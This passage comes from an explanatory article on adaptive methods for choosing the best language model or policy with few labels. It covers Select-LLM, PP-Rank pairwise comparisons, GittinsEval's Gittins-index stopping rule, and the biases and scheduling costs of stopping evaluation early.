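where Pⱼ is the current probability that model j is the best. They label the prompt with the lowest value, then raise the probabilities of the models whose answers were closest to the reference answer.

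Suppose A has a 50% chance of being the best model, B 40% and C 10%. On one prompt, A and B give similar answers (similarity 0.9) and C differs from both (0.2), so the expected agreement is 0.82. On a second prompt, A and C give similar answers (0.9) and B differs from both (0.3), so the expected agreement is 0.65. Select-LLM labels the second prompt, which has the lower expected agreement, because its reference answer will help to separate the two leading models.

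Across 23 datasets, Select-LLM found the best model with 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest competing method on each. The saving was smallest on Russian–English translation and largest on news summaries. On six datasets, a simpler rule that labels the prompts with the least agreement did better at first, for up to 16% of the budget.

A team that stops early with this method can choose a model well below the best. On GSM8K, with enough labels to find the best model in 70% of runs, the worst 5% of Select-LLM's choices scored at least 14.4% below the best. With the same number of labels on randomly chosen prompts, the figure was 2.4%. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 9.8% and 3.8%. This is probably because the researchers chose the model with the highest average on the labelled prompts, and a few prompts selected for disagreement don't represent the whole set. At larger budgets, Select-LLM's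 losses were usually the smallest.

Select-LLM reduces the number of labels needed but not the amount of generation, because every model must first answer every prompt. It also needs reference answers and has no rule for when to stop. Durmazkeser and colleagues did not test it with LLM judges or human preferences.

### Adaptive pairwise comparisons

A leaderboard based on human votes can also direct comparisons toward uncertain pairs. Sargent and colleagues designed PP-Rank for this situation. It gives more weight to votes on rarely chosen pairs, so every pair needs a minimum probability of selection. With many models, that minimum takes up much of the budget. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so guaranteeing each pair 1% of the comparisons leaves only 34% to direct toward uncertain pairs. With fifty policies, the minimum can't exceed 0.08%, and a vote on a pair chosen that rarely would have a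 weight of more than 1,200.

A good judge lets the team lower the minimum probability. If the judge's verdicts remove half the variance of the human votes, the team can roughly halve the minimum and keep the same precision. This frees more of the budget for cheap or informative pairs, which is the source of PP-Rank's savings in simulations. Sargent and colleagues also prove that if human votes contain some randomness that no judge can predict, shrinking the minimum to zero loses precision.

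### Stopping when more scores are not worth their price

If the two best policies are equal, like the base policy and its clone, a fixed-confidence rule keeps requiring more evidence. A team can avoid this by accepting any policy within a stated tolerance of the best, as Ao and colleagues did with the banking requests. It can also compare the cost of the next batch with its expected benefit.

The *Gittins index*, which the statistician John Gittins developed in the 1970s, does this for one policy at a time. It is the value that a known alternative would need for the team to be indifferent between taking the alternative now and paying to evaluate the policy further. Suppose a policy's estimated value is 0.70, and one more batch will show it to be either 0.80 or 0.60, with equal probability. The batch costs the equivalent of 0.01 in quality. If the alternative is worth α, between 0.60 and 0.80,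 paying for the batch yields on average

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × α − 0.01,

which is more than α as long as α is below 0.78. The index is therefore 0.78. If the batch cost 0.03, the index would fall to 0.74. Promising, uncertain and cheap policies have the highest indices.

GittinsEval, from Xie and colleagues, always evaluates the policy with the highest index. It stops when that policy has answered every question, because no unfinished policy is then worth evaluating further. If the budget runs out earlier, it recommends the policy with the highest estimate minus one standard deviation. It would therefore recommend a policy at 0.80 ± 0.01 over one at 0.82 ± 0.05.

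The researchers tested the method on existing results from GSM8K, PIQA (questions about everyday physics), AlpacaEval and MMLU, with between 103 and 1,500 candidates. It often reached almost zero regret after spending 1–2% of the cost of a full evaluation, and its stopping rule typically ended the evaluation at 1–10%. A rule that fully evaluates at least one candidate cannot stop much sooner on GSM8K, because with 122 equally expensive candidates, one complete evaluation is 0.8% of the total cost.

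These savings depend on how much the team values quality. At the researchers' setting, 100 calls count as much as one percentage point of accuracy when all candidates cost the same. A company with millions of users might pay for many thousands of calls to gain that point, so it should set a higher value on quality and expect to stop later. The researchers also chose this setting using the same benchmarks, and the better of their two versions took its starting assumptions from the benchmark results, which a team wouldn't have in advance.

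The index rule is provably optimal if the policies are independent, the estimates follow normal distributions and the team may deploy only a fully evaluated policy. Its optimality doesn't guarantee any particular chance of finding the best policy.

### What the savings cost

Dropping a policy early biases its ordinary average. Suppose two equally good policies answer 100 prompts, with σ_d = 0.2, and the team drops the one with the lower average. On average, the dropped policy looks 0.008 worse than it is, and no later prompts correct this. The survivor's first-round average is too high by the same amount, though further prompts dilute the error. A team that wants to publish the gap should measure it again on new prompts.

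Spending the budget step by step also makes the lower part of the ranking less accurate. In the successive-halving example, four of the eight policies answer only 100 prompts. Two of these four with a gap of 0.02 would be ranked in the wrong order 16% of the time, compared with 4.2% under an even split. A step-by-step method therefore suits a team that will deploy one policy, but an even split is better for ranking all of them.

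Adaptive methods can also take longer because each step must wait for earlier results. The delay matters little when a judge answers within seconds, but human reviews may take days. Ao and colleagues found that sending more cases to reviewers could create a backlog and delay the evidence needed to stop. Three rounds of successive halving are much easier to schedule with human raters than a method that chooses every response separately.
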